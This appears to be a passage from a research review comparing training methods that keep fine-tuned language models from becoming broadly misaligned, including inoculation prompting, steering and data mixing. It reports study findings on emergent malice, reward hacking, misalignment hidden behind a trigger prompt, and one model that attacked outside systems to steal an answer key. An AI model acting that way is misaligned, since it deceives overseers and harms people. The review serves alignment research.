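- Coherence, a judge model's rating of whether the answers make sense.

A model can do well on one of these and badly on another.

### Good scores that hide a loss

Training loss is the least informative of the five because the intervention itself changes it. Inoculation prompts lowered the loss for Grant and colleagues, and a protective steering vector raised it, so a difference in loss between the two methods doesn't show which model learned more.

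A model that fits its training text well may still not use what it has learned after deployment. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, describe how a model can learn a trait but show it mainly when the prompt contains something that was always there in training. They trained a Qwen2.5 model on French answers in capital letters, with a fixed prompt asking for the capitals. When they tested it without the prompt, it no longer wrote in capitals, as intended, but it also wrote almost no French. Training with many rewordings of the prompt brought back the French without the capitals. In most of their other experiments, rewording also brought back some of the unwanted trait.

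Testing on held-out items can fail to reveal this kind of problem if the items closely resemble the training data. Riché and Warncke also trained models on maths solutions written in Spanish and in capital letters. Adding an irrelevant sentence to the training prompt made no difference on held-out maths problems, where both traits were already close to their maximum, but it changed how far the traits spread to general chat requests.

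Good held-out scores don't guarantee coherence either. When Kaczér and colleagues trained a model on insecure code with a steering coefficient of 1, it learned the narrow task as well as it did without steering (51.5% against 51.6%), but more than half of its answers to general questions were incoherent. Coherence can also suffer when a wanted trait spreads well. One variant of the inoculation adapter by Riché and colleagues kept about as much of the wanted trait as ordinary fine-tuning did, but in three of nine setups the model trained with it gave less coherent answers than a model trained on clean data.

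MMLU mostly tests what the model knew before fine-tuning. In Chen and Arditi's *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, the MMLU score stayed the same while accuracy on the newly taught facts fell from 93% to 79%. Tang and colleagues found that varying the steering strength changed the MMLU score by at most 2.1 percentage points, even when the model's refusals changed considerably.

A model can score well on coherence without having learned anything, because the original model was already coherent. The result also depends on how researchers summarize the scores. If every answer fell from 95 to 55 on the judge's scale, the number of answers above 50 would not change. Riché and colleagues report the average score for this reason. Researchers should compare the model with one that received ordinary fine-tuning, because fine-tuning does some damage by itself. Domingues and colleagues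 found that it lowered coherence in all eight of their models and ability in some.

### Two confounds

Riché and colleagues point out that a method that stops all learning also stops misalignment. With a learning rate of zero, for example, the model keeps its original low misalignment rate. The problem is harder to notice when an intervention only slows training, which leaves the model in roughly the state of an ordinary run that stopped early. Schreiber and Goldstein found that stopping early was often enough to avoid emergent misalignment. A good control would be an ordinary run that stops once it has learned as much of the task as the protected model. If that run is no more misaligned than the protected model, the method is no better than stopping early.

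The second confound arises when the wanted trait is narrow and the unwanted trait is a broader version of it, as with bad medical advice and general malice. Any method that limits generalisation then appears to block the unwanted trait selectively. For example, a KL penalty on unrelated prompts discourages the model from changing its answers about cooking or travel. That blocks malice, but it would also block French, clearer explanations or a politer tone if the developer wanted those everywhere. Riché and colleagues therefore pair traits that can both generalise.

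They argue that developers rarely want to limit all generalisation. That is probably right for general skills, but some changes should stay narrow. A law firm might want its house style in contracts but not in emails. A test in which the wanted trait is narrow suits such cases, but it can't show what would happen to a trait that should generalise.

How a KL penalty ranks against other methods depends on the test. *Selective Generalization* (Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues, 2025) compared seven methods and found that a simple KL penalty worked best. In one of its two experiments, the wanted trait, giving bad medical advice, was narrow. But in the nine setups where the wanted trait should spread, a KL penalty did worse than the other established methods.

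The second confound probably isn't the whole explanation, because the other experiment by Azarbal and colleagues rewarded generalisation. They trained a small Gemma model on greatest-common-divisor problems in which any answer the user proposed was correct. The model also got better at finding remainders, which weren't in the data, but it started to agree with users who were wrong. The two groups also applied the penalty to different text. Azarbal's group used examples of the behaviour they wanted to preserve, such as correcting a user about a capital city, while Riché's group used neutral instructions.

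### Suppression and retention

Riché and colleagues measure how much of the unwanted trait a method prevents with the formula

suppression = (U_ordinary − U_method) / (U_ordinary − U_original)

U is the rate of the unwanted trait after ordinary fine-tuning, after fine-tuning with the method, and in the original model. A suppression of 0 means that the method did nothing, and 1 means that the trait stayed at its original level. The matching ratio for the wanted trait W is

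retention = (W_method − W_original) / (W_clean − W_original)

W_clean comes from ordinary fine-tuning on a version of the data that contains only the wanted trait. When no such version exists, ordinary fine-tuning on the original data can be used instead. The researchers use the ratio to put their nine setups on a common scale.

Suppose the training data consist of malicious answers in French, and the developer wants the model to learn to answer in French but not to be malicious. Suppose training on clean data would also produce answers in French 90% of the time.

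| | Malicious answers | French answers | Suppression | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2% | 10% | – | – |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 42% | 90% | 0 | 1 |
| Method A | 2% | 10% | 1 | 0 |
| Method B | 6% | 82% | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Method C | 22% | 90% | 0.5 | 1 |

Method A ranks first on suppression even though it learned nothing. Riché and colleagues choose between settings using a score equal to suppression plus retention minus 1. Method A and ordinary fine-tuning both score 0, Method C scores 0.5 and Method B scores 0.8. The score weights suppression and retention equally, which would not suit a developer who can't tolerate any malice.

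The researchers also limit each ratio to between 0 and 1 so that one extreme result can't dominate an average. This hides some failures, because a method gets the same suppression score whether it has no effect or makes the unwanted trait worse than ordinary fine-tuning does.

The ratios become unreliable when ordinary fine-tuning changes little. In the experiments by Kaczér and colleagues, fine-tuning on insecure code raised the 7-billion-parameter model's general misalignment only from 0.1% to 4.0%, so a difference of 0.4 percentage points in misalignment changes suppression by about 0.1.

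### Matching the strength of methods

Method C may have scored lower than Method B only because it was set too weakly, so the scores don't show that Method B is better. If a stronger setting of Method C gave 6% malicious answers and 86% French ones, its suppression would equal Method B's and its retention would be higher, at 0.95.

Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing methods at equal suppression, as Chen and Arditi did by matching hallucination scores. They can also test each method at several strengths and plot retention against suppression, with one point for each strength, as Ustaomeroglu and Qu did for BLOCK-EM and competing methods. The best available trade-offs form the Pareto frontier, the set of points that no other point beats on one measure without doing worse on the other.

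Grant and colleagues instead compared the methods at settings where the model learned to write in capitals, the harmless trait in their evil training data, to a similar degree. They adjusted the strength of inoculation prompting by changing the number of prompts they drew from during training, since using more prompts weakened the protection. With three prompts, 54.8% of the model's text was in capitals, close to the 50.8% with a steering coefficient of 2. The evil scores were also similar, at 31.5 for inoculation and 37.5 for steering, compared with 91.9 without protection. Comparing a single prompt with a coefficient of 1 would have made inoculation look far better, because a single prompt almost eliminated the evil trait, but it also kept the model from learning to write in capitals.

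Tuning can also bias a comparison, because the best of ten attempts at one method will usually beat a single attempt at another. Riché and colleagues put their own method, inoculation adapters, at a disadvantage in four setups. They reported the best of three variants for inoculation prompting and preventative steering, but used the first version of each inoculation adapter.

Training runs also differ by chance, since the random seed affects the order of the data and the starting values of the adapter. Azarbal and colleagues found little variation between runs in their medical experiment but a lot in their maths experiment, so one run may be enough in some settings and misleading in others. Many papers still use only one run. Domingues and colleagues trained once for each of 104 combinations of model and dataset, and they acknowledge that their error estimates leave out variation between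 runs. Riché and colleagues used the same seed throughout. Their error bars in the misalignment setups probably understate the uncertainty even within a single run, because the calculation treats ten answers to the same question as independent.

### Five methods on four harmful datasets

Kaczér and colleagues compared methods by whether they prevent broad misalignment, preserve the narrow lesson, allow harmless tasks to be learned and keep answers coherent. They tested five methods:

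- A KL penalty on the training examples themselves.
- LDIFS, which penalises the squared distance between the trained and original models' activations at every fifth layer.
- Preventative steering with an evil vector and a coefficient of 5.
- Inoculation prompting with the system prompt "You are an evil, malicious assistant."
- Interleaving, which mixes ordinary chat examples into the training data, here an extra 5%.

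They also tried to choose the extra examples more carefully. For each candidate, they measured the average loss per token on the answer, both in the original model and in several deliberately misaligned models. The score is

(loss in misaligned models − loss in original model) / (loss in original model + ε)

where ε is a small number that stops very low losses from dominating. Ignoring ε, an answer with losses of 2 and 1 scores 1, while one with losses of 1.1 and 1 scores 0.1. A high score means that a misaligned model predicts the answer badly, so training on it should push against misalignment. Many of the top-scoring answers were refusals, which made the trained models less coherent, so the researchers removed them. They call the resulting method Interleaving++. The misaligned models used for scoring never came from the dataset under test.

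The main experiments used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and four datasets of 5,400 examples each: insecure code and subtly bad legal, medical and security advice. Each pair in the table gives the misalignment rate on general questions, then the rate on held-out questions in the training field. The second rate should stay close to that of ordinary fine-tuning. All figures are percentages, and the last column averages over the four datasets.

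| Training | Code | Legal | Medical | Security | Incoherent general answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.1 / 3.0 | 0.1 / 0.0 | 0.1 / 0.2 | 0.1 / 1.9 | 1.1 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0 / 51.6 | 25.3 / 22.7 | 19.8 / 51.7 | 26.3 / 16.8 | 18.1 |
| KL penalty | 0.4 / 25.7 | 2.2 / 8.7 | 1.6 / 35.8 | 2.0 / 6.6 | 1.3 |
| LDIFS | 3.6 / 53.0 | 26.8 / 22.0 | 20.2 / 51.3 | 24.4 / 17.7 | 17.8 |
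| Preventative steering | 0.1 / 51.3 | 1.0 / 3.9 | 0.2 / 29.7 | 1.8 / 6.2 | 4.1 |
| Inoculation prompting | 1.9 / 53.2 | 16.5 / 18.1 | 9.8 / 52.5 | 17.9 / 14.7 | 14.0 |
| Interleaving, random examples | 0.6 / 51.7 | 2.3 / 21.2 | 4.4 / 52.0 | 1.4 / 17.2 | 18.5 |
| Interleaving++ | 0.3 / 52.8 | 0.8 / 21.7 | 1.5 / 52.4 | 1.3 / 18.2 | 13.4 |

Averaged over the datasets, preventative steering had a suppression score of 0.97 but a retention score of only 0.51, where retention is measured relative to ordinary fine-tuning. Interleaving++ had a suppression score of 0.95 and fully retained the narrow task, but its answers were much less coherent than those from steering. The KL penalty gave results similar to steering, with slightly lower suppression and retention, and LDIFS had almost no effect.

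These averages partly reflect the steering coefficient of 5. On medical advice, steering with a coefficient of 1 gives a suppression of 0.88 and full retention, close to the result for Interleaving++, and far fewer answers are incoherent than with a coefficient of 5. On legal advice, a coefficient of 1 gives a suppression of only 0.63 and a retention of 0.60, and no other coefficient comes close to Interleaving++ on both measures. Interleaving++ therefore has a clear advantage on some datasets and a small one on others.

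In the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, steering interfered more with the narrow lesson. After ordinary fine-tuning on medical advice, the model gave bad answers to 64.3% of medical questions, and steering at the same coefficient cut this to 3.2%. The rate fell from 31.3% to 0.9% for legal advice and from 25.3% to 2.1% for security advice. The model still learned most of the insecure coding. On the three advice datasets, it learned very little of anything the researchers measured, so its low misalignment rates there are hard to distinguish from the first confound. The researchers did not retune the coefficient for the larger model, so a weaker vector might have done better.

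Each of these scores comes from one run. The same KL setting on legal advice has a general misalignment rate of 2.2% in the main comparison and 3.0% in the tuning results, so differences of about one percentage point are weak evidence.

### Harmless tasks and reinforcement learning

The narrow lesson in these datasets is harmful, so a method might suppress it without affecting ordinary learning. Kaczér and colleagues therefore built OpSwap, their arithmetic test with swapped operators, in four tiers. Tier 0 uses normal arithmetic. Tier 1 swaps + and ×, so 4 + 2 equals 8. Tier 2 also swaps − and ÷, and tier 3 cycles the meanings of all four symbols. The original model solved 41% of the problems in tier 0 and almost none in the others.

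Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy to between 30% and 38% in tiers 1 to 3. Steering, inoculation prompting, LDIFS and interleaving gave similar results. With the KL penalty, accuracy stayed at 0%, 1% and 0%, the same as before training. The original model assigns very low probability to the new answers, so learning them incurs a large penalty. The same penalty didn't stop the model from learning to answer questions in Faroese, where it scored 44.6% against 41.6% for ordinary fine-tuning. The penalty may seriously hinder learning only when a task contradicts what the model has already learned.

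Reinforcement learning gave the opposite result for steering and KL. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO on 1,000 school maths problems, with three seeds per method. They then tested it on 100 new problems without the vector or prompt.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 66.3% |
| GRPO | 90.7% |
| With steering, coefficient 1 | 66.0% |
| With steering, coefficient 5 | 38.3% |
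| With KL penalty, weight 0.1 | 87.7% |
| With inoculation prompting | 91.0% |
| With 5% interleaving | 91.3% |
| With 20% interleaving | 93.7% |

Steering with a coefficient of 1 erased the whole gain from training, and a coefficient of 5 left the model much worse than it was before training. Results with steering also varied widely between seeds, with a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. Prompting the model to be evil didn't cause this damage, so the problem seems to come from the vector's effect on the model's attempts rather than from evil itself.

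This small experiment used only one vector and two coefficients. Nothing in the maths problems would push the model towards misalignment, so the experiment measured only how much steering hurt performance. That effect may depend on the trait. Steering with Ward and colleagues' cheating vector did not clearly hurt performance when half of the problems in the arithmetic game offered no way to cheat.

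### Is mixing in ordinary data enough?

Kaczér and colleagues conclude that interleaving carefully chosen data is currently the best way to prevent emergent misalignment during fine-tuning. They estimate that choosing the examples takes only about 0.7 GPU-hours, and that the same examples could be reused across a hundred fine-tuning runs, which would take 80 GPU-hours in total.

Choosing the examples helped less consistently in the larger model. With 5% extra data, Interleaving++ left general misalignment at 4.0% after fine-tuning on legal advice and 5.7% after security advice, slightly more than random examples did. It did better than random examples on medical advice and code, and on all four datasets with 50% extra data. Having the original model write the answers to randomly chosen prompts also worked well, and the larger model's answers were much more coherent with this method than with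 Interleaving++.

Azarbal and colleagues were less successful with mixing. They added about 300 examples of good behaviour to bad medical advice, roughly as many as a 5% mixture contains, but this did not prevent broad misalignment. Giving those examples enough weight to prevent it made the model worse at the task. They counted any answer below 80 out of 100 for alignment as misaligned, whereas Kaczér's group used a cutoff of 30, so part of the disagreement may come from mildly bad answers that scored between the two cutoffs. The choice of examples mattered in Azarbal's experiments too, where a more varied set of safety examples worked better.

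A more serious objection is that mixing may hide misalignment instead of preventing it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary chat. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of answers to the usual general questions were misaligned. When the researchers added a system prompt with an instruction to format answers as Python strings, the rate on the same questions was 25.0%. It was still 22.3% when only 20% of the training examples were insecure code. These rates are averages over at least three training runs.

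The model had apparently learned to be malicious in contexts that resembled the insecure code and well behaved elsewhere. The ordinary chat examples make the two kinds of context easy to tell apart. Kaczér and colleagues asked each of their general questions in three formats, which might reveal some of this context-dependent behavior in models trained on code. But they did not add legal or medical cues to the questions, so models trained on legal or medical advice with Interleaving++ could have the same hidden problem.

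## Direct comparisons of the methods

Kaczér and colleagues left CAFT out of their comparison, and the lessons they wanted the model to learn were narrow versions of the unwanted ones. In June 2026, Riché and colleagues compared CAFT, preventative steering, inoculation prompting, a KL penalty and their own method, inoculation adapters, in nine setups where both the wanted and unwanted traits could spread to new kinds of input. Like preventative steering, both inoculation methods supply the unwanted trait during training, inoculation prompting through words and inoculation adapters through extra weights.

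### Supplying the trait with a prompt

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on school maths problems answered in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model to do both in general conversation. When each training example began with the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered in English but still often in capitals when tested without the prompt. When the training prompt was about capitals instead, the model still often answered in Spanish but not in capitals. (A paper by Wichers and colleagues has the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*.)

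A developer can also attach the prompt to only part of the data. After training on an even mix of Spanish and French answers, GPT-4.1 answered in Spanish about 60% of the time. When only the Spanish half of the training data carried the Spanish prompt, it reliably answered in French.

Tan's group used one general prompt, "You are a malicious, evil assistant," against emergent misalignment. It greatly reduced the broad misalignment caused by insecure code, reward hacking and unpopular aesthetic preferences, and the models still learned each narrow behaviour. A developer might therefore add such a prompt to every run as a precaution. Wichers and colleagues tested whether this does harm when the data don't contain the unwanted behaviour. They found no significant loss of performance in any of their settings, though one model, trained on Reddit replies, became worse at following instructions.

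The prompt seems to work through the behavior it leads the model to predict. Tan's group first taught a Qwen model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish and another called Alice writes in capitals. They then fine-tuned it on Spanish answers in capitals. Adding the prompt "You are Bob" during this fine-tuning limited how much the model learned to answer in Spanish, about as well as explicitly asking for Spanish did. "You are Alice" was less effective against capitals.

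Finding a good prompt can be hard. In Wichers and colleagues' sycophancy experiment, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" removed much of the benefit. A forum post, *How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment*, describes a dataset of more realistic reward hacks where none of the first prompts tried cleanly reduced misalignment.

Riché and colleagues found that the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt often failed to make their models misaligned before fine-tuning, perhaps because the models refused. They wrote ten rewordings and kept the most effective, which asked the model to play "a villainous and wicked advisor". The first prompt's weakness may explain why one nearly identical to it gave Kaczér and colleagues only modest protection in a small Qwen model.

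### Supplying the trait with an adapter

An inoculation adapter can supply a trait that the model won't or can't show on request. Leaving out scaling constants, each adapted weight matrix is

- during task training: W + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂
- at deployment: W + B₂A₂

where B₁A₁ is the frozen inoculation adapter, which has already learned the unwanted trait, and B₂A₂ is the task adapter, which learns from the task data.

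The basic version applies the inoculation adapter at full strength to every token. Riché's group also built a gated version, which learns how much of it each token needs. An adapter of rank r passes information through r channels, and the gate computes a number between 0 and 1 for each channel from the token's activation vector x:

g = σ(Gx + b)

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and training adjusts G and b. The inoculation adapter contributes B₁(g ⊙ A₁x), where ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. If A₁x = (2, 1) and g = (0.5, 0.1), the channels carry (1, 0.1). The gates start half open and learn 30 times as fast as the task adapter, which might otherwise learn the trait before the gates adjust.

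A third version, the complementary-gated adapter, turns the task adapter down wherever it turns the inoculation adapter up:

B₁(g ⊙ A₁x) + B₂((1 − g) ⊙ A₂x)

The factor 1 − g also shrinks the task adapter's gradient, so the task adapter learns less from tokens on which the inoculation adapter is most active. This resembles gradient routing, except that the model learns the mask for each token and the developer doesn't have to label anything. However, the developer removes the gates before deployment, so the task adapter runs at full strength after training at reduced strength, which could exaggerate whatever it has learned.

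### The nine setups

The table shows the traits in each setup. Most of the task datasets had 4,000 or 5,000 examples, while the cipher needed 50,000.

| Model | Wanted trait | Unwanted trait |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Stating confidence levels | Poetic style |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | Citing academic sources | Misalignment from medical advice |
| OLMo-2-32B-Instruct | Technical terms | Misalignment from financial advice |
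| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | French | Capital letters |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | French | Misalignment from extreme-sports advice |
| Qwen3-32B | Advertising products | Misalignment from extreme-sports advice |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | French | Writing in a cipher |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Capital letters | Hate speech |
| Gemma-2-27B (base model) | Capital letters | Sycophancy |

In the fifth setup, for example, Riché and colleagues had GPT-4.1 translate the answers in an existing dataset of dangerous extreme-sports recommendations into French. GPT-4.1 also wrote harmless French answers as clean data for comparison. For the inoculation adapter, they took 5,000 prompts from an unrelated chat dataset and had Qwen3-32B rewrite the answers to be egregiously misaligned. They trained the inoculation adapter on this data for one epoch and froze it. Then they trained the task adapter on the French sports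 advice for one epoch and deleted the inoculation adapter.

The finished model gave ten answers to each of Betley's 48 general questions. A judge, GPT-4.1-mini, rated each answer's coherence and harmfulness from 0 to 100. For each score, the researchers averaged the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge assigned to each. For example, if the judge assigned a probability of 75% to 80 and 25% to 60, the score would be 75. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored above 50 for coherence and above 70 for harmfulness.

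In this setup, the basic and gated adapters reduced misalignment more than inoculation prompting did, and the models produced a similar amount of French. The complementary-gated adapter did about as well as prompting.

### Results across the setups

Riché and colleagues averaged suppression and retention over the nine setups. Among the four existing methods, inoculation prompting and preventative steering had the best average trade-offs. Neither beat the other on both measures, which fits Grant and colleagues' finding that the two gave similar results once matched for strength. CAFT did worse, and the KL penalty did worst.

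The adapters extended the frontier at different points. The basic adapter suppressed the unwanted trait most strongly but kept less of the wanted trait than prompting or steering did. The gated adapter kept about as much of the wanted trait as steering did and suppressed more of the unwanted one. The complementary-gated adapter kept about as much of the wanted trait as ordinary fine-tuning did and suppressed the unwanted one about as much as steering did. It was deployed at full strength, which may have contributed to this high retention and perhaps also to its lower coherence in three setups.

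The confidence intervals for these averages come from resampling only nine setups and are too wide to show how much better the adapters are than prompting or steering. Riché and colleagues plot the individual setups without giving a table of values, but the trade-offs clearly differ a lot between setups. A developer with a new pair of traits therefore couldn't safely choose a method from the average ranking, and the researchers know of no way to predict the best choice before training.

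They suggest two reasons for the adapters' success. First, an adapter can bring out a trait more strongly than a prompt can. Second, if the task adapter does learn some of the trait, it may rely on features that the inoculation adapter supplies, which disappear when the developer deletes that adapter. This second reason, which the study doesn't test directly, resembles the absorption argument for gradient routing.

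### When a prompt can't produce the trait

The last three setups use traits that the researchers expected prompts to elicit poorly. In the first, the model learns from French answers written in a cipher. The cipher shifts the first letter of each word forward by 7 places, the second by 8, and so on, so "oui" becomes "vcr". Llama couldn't write in this cipher even when a prompt explained the rule, so the prompt elicited little of the trait.

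The wanted trait here was coherent French, whether encoded or not. Ordinary fine-tuning slowly taught the model to write encoded French. On a scale from 0 to 1, the quality of the decoded text rose from near 0 after 5,000 examples to above 0.20 after 50,000. With any of the three adapters attached, the model learned to write unencoded French, even though the training data contained none, and didn't reliably learn the cipher. Inoculation prompting didn't prevent the model from learning the cipher.

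In the hate-speech setup, the safety-trained Qwen model refused to exhibit the trait, and prompting again failed, but the adapters worked. In the base-model setup, where the model follows instructions unreliably, only the three adapters suppressed any sycophancy, and only partly. Preventative steering did well in the first two setups but failed in the base-model setup. CAFT was slightly better than prompting across the three setups.

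For the base model, Riché and colleagues also trained a temporary adapter for following instructions. They kept it attached while they trained the inoculation adapter on sycophantic conversations, so that the inoculation adapter had only flattery left to learn. Without the temporary adapter, the inoculation adapter would have learned to follow instructions too, and the task adapter might then have learned neither behavior.

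### How fair the comparison is

The baselines had some advantages over the adapters. Riché's group reported the best of three variants of prompting and steering in the four misalignment setups, and the best of three strengths of the KL penalty in every setup. They chose the best by the same scores that they reported, so chance would have raised the baselines' scores slightly. Three of the four researchers had worked on Tan's paper, so they had a stake in inoculation prompting too.

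Other choices favoured the adapters. Three of the nine setups were included because prompts can't elicit the trait, and these make up a third of the average. The comparison also included three versions of the adapters but only one steering strength. Three versions can cover more of a frontier than one, and in Kaczér and colleagues' medical experiment a weaker vector kept much more of the narrow lesson. Testing steering at several strengths in each setup would show whether it could reach the same trade-offs as the gated adapters.

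The steering vectors were also built from less information about the trait. The adapters learned from thousands of written examples, but each vector came from the model's own responses to prompts. In the hate-speech setup, an uncensored version of Qwen3-32B wrote the adapter's training data, while the vector came from a model that mostly refused. Grant and colleagues got steering to work in a similar case by computing the vector from another model's answers. Riché's group could similarly have computed a vector from the adapter's training examples, which would have been a better test of whether extra weights outperform a vector.

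CAFT is the hardest method to judge from this study. Riché and colleagues tested only their own variant, which takes its directions from the inoculation adapter, and they tested it in only one configuration. Also, a cipher or a poetic style may not lie along a few directions, as misalignment seems to. The results show that this variant is a weak general-purpose method, but we can't tell from them how the original would do on the four misalignment setups.

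The KL penalty was almost bound to do badly, because it limits all generalisation and every wanted trait here was meant to spread.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu, Ward's group and Kaczér's group also each found that a method of their own did best. Researchers who know their own method well usually set it up better than competing methods, even when they try to be fair, so someone with no method in the comparison needs to check all of these rankings.

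### What each method requires

The methods also differ in what a developer must have before training starts.

| Method | What the developer supplies | Needs a misaligned model first? | Main extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAFT (original) | Someone to recognise the trait in sample passages | Yes | A discarded fine-tuning run |
| Preventative steering | Prompts that produce the trait, and a judge | No | Generating and scoring answers |
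| BLOCK-EM | An SAE, test prompts and a judge | Yes | Steering tests on hundreds of latents, then an extra forward pass per batch |
| GRAFT | A monitor that flags some bad attempts, and preferably tasks without loopholes | No | Practice on those tasks |
| Inoculation prompting | A description of the trait | No | Almost none |
| Inoculation adapter | Thousands of examples of the trait | Yes, as an adapter | A short training run |
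| KL penalty | Neutral text | No | Extra passes through the trained and original models |

GRAFT is the only method in the table that needs labels on the training examples, and those labels can be incomplete. The KL penalty is the only one that can be used without any idea of what the unwanted trait might be, though the original CAFT might reveal an unexpected trait.

Some of the methods take less work per task for a company that fine-tunes often. It could reuse a persona vector or an inoculation adapter on many tasks with the same base model, because neither depends on the task data. The latents that BLOCK-EM found using financial advice data also worked on other datasets.

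Inoculation prompting changes only the text of the training examples, so Tan and colleagues could use it on GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, without access to the weights or activations. This is a practical advantage that the scores don't measure, since all the other methods in the table require control of the training code.

### Use in production models

Anthropic used inoculation prompting in training Claude Opus 4.6, a released model. The model's *Sabotage Risk Report* (February 2026) lists the method among the measures against reward hacking and says that the company applied it in its "highest-risk settings", which included reinforcement learning on some maths problems. Anthropic also had an earlier Claude model rate how far each training environment might encourage power-seeking. Maths environments with an inoculation prompt received the highest rating, though it was only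 18 out of 100.

Riché and colleagues cite an earlier Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and others in which inoculation prompting reduced the emergent misalignment caused by reward hacking by 75 to 90% in production reinforcement learning. The model could still learn to cheat, but the cheating led to much less misbehaviour of other kinds. The effect on Opus 4.6 is harder to isolate because Anthropic had also introduced new tools for finding faulty rewards. The company reports that reward hacking was generally no more common in Opus 4.6 than in earlier models, despite much more reinforcement learning.

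In reinforcement learning, a prompt that asks for cheating can also make the model cheat more in its attempts, which become its training data. Riché and colleagues describe recontextualization, a variant by Azarbal's group that avoids this. The model makes its attempts under a prompt that discourages the bad behaviour, and is then trained on those attempts paired with a prompt that encourages the behaviour.

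In *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker* (August 2026), Qi, Wright and colleagues trained a large Claude model on 80 production environments they knew were hackable. In simulated tests, the model attacked outside computer systems to steal an answer key. The researchers recommend inoculation prompting for the reward hacking that gets past other safeguards, alongside closer checks of training environments and transcripts.

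There appears to be no public report of a developer using CAFT, preventative steering, BLOCK-EM, GRAFT or inoculation adapters to train a production model. Companies disclose few details of their training, so some may have used these methods without saying so.

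## Side effects that trait and task scores miss

A model can score well on suppression, retention, general knowledge and coherence but still have changed in ways these scores miss. It may refuse harmful requests more or less often than before, or still have the unwanted trait in contexts the test questions don't cover.

### An audit of refusals

Chen and Arditi recommended preventative steering because it kept MMLU scores steady, but they did not test whether steered models still refuse harmful requests. Tang and colleagues later tested this by fine-tuning three models on sycophantic or hallucinated answers while adding the matching persona vector at one layer, with coefficients from 0 to 3. They then removed the vector and gave the models harmful requests from HarmBench, StrongREJECT and XSTest.

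The table shows how often the models gave harmful answers on HarmBench, and how much of the trait remained at the highest coefficient.

| Model and trait | Harmful answers, no steering | Harmful answers, coefficient 3 | Trait, coefficient 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, hallucination | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, hallucination | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, hallucination | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0% |
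| Llama-3.1-8B, sycophancy | 8.2% | 11.9% | 27.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, sycophancy | 20% | 14% | 59.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, sycophancy | 48% | 48% | 76.4% |

With the hallucination vector, harmful answers became much rarer in all three models, although the models still hallucinated most of the time. Most of the drop in harmful answers came at coefficients up to 1.25, where hallucination was still above 96%. Coherence and MMLU scores barely changed, so a developer who checked only those scores and hallucination would have concluded that weak steering did almost nothing.

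Results on StrongREJECT were similar, but on XSTest the smaller Qwen model still complied with 25 to 30% of unsafe requests and the larger one with 37 to 43%. More steering wasn't always safer. Llama's rate on HarmBench fell to a low of 14.5% at a coefficient of 2.25 and then rose again.

Sycophancy steering had smaller effects, which varied by benchmark. In the larger Qwen model, HarmBench showed no change, the StrongREJECT score fell from 67% to 61%, and compliance on XSTest rose from 42% to 59%. In Llama, HarmBench got worse while XSTest improved slightly. Each figure comes from a single training run, so differences of a few points may be due to chance, but the drops of 39 to 85 points with the hallucination vector are far too large and consistent for that.

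Fine-tuning had probably caused much of the loss of refusals that steering then seemed to reverse. Without steering, Llama gave harmful answers 61% of the time after training on hallucinated answers and 8% of the time after training on sycophantic ones, and both Qwen models showed a similar gap. Training a model to answer questions it has no basis for answering may teach it to answer everything. Tang's group suggests that the vector mostly counteracted this effect. But they give no HarmBench results for the original models, so it isn't clear whether steering brought refusals back to their original level or beyond it.

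XSTest was designed largely to catch models that refuse harmless requests, but the audit used only its unsafe prompts. More refusals could therefore mean that the steered models had regained the ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, or that they had started refusing too much.

Tang and colleagues conclude that the hallucination vector acts more strongly on refusal than on hallucination. That may overstate the difference. Nearly every answer counted as a hallucination before steering, so the tendency to hallucinate could have weakened a lot before the score changed. But the larger Qwen model's HarmBench rate also started near its maximum, and it still fell to 6.3%.

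### Vectors that overlap with refusal

Researchers can find a refusal direction the same way they find a persona vector, by subtracting a model's average activations on harmless requests from those on harmful ones. If a trait vector has a component along the refusal direction, steering with that vector also changes how readily the model refuses.

Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, measured this in six models by steering at inference. They used vectors for traits with no obvious link to refusal and combined them with simple jailbreaks, prompts that try to talk a model out of refusing. In five of the six models, the cosine between a vector and the refusal direction correlated with the vector's effect on one of these attacks at between −0.92 and −0.95. The more a vector pointed away from refusal, the more often the attack succeeded. The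 smallest model, with 3 billion parameters, showed no such relationship.

The effect of a trait's vector was hard to predict from the trait's name. For example, a vector for opposing LGBTQ rights pointed towards refusal, so it made attacks less successful, but it also made Qwen models refuse many more harmless requests.

Preventative steering should have the opposite effect from steering at inference, because training compensates for whatever the vector adds. Suppose a vector has a score of −0.3 along the refusal direction, and training on the data alone would not change refusal. At a coefficient of 3, the vector contributes −0.9, and training adjusts the weights to contribute +0.9, which cancels it. Once the developer removes the vector, the model refuses more than it did before training. A vector with a score of +0.3 would leave it refusing less. A developer who finds that a vector increases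 refusal at inference could therefore wrongly expect the same result from using it in training.

Tang's results fit this account if their hallucination vector points away from refusal. This is plausible because the vector contrasts invented answers with answers that admit ignorance, and "I don't know" is somewhat like "I can't help with that". *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) offers some support. It examined several refusal directions, including ones for requests that are unclear or beyond the model's abilities. Adding these made models refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless, though more gradually than adding the safety-related directions did. But Tang's group did not measure how much the hallucination vector overlaps with refusal in their own models.

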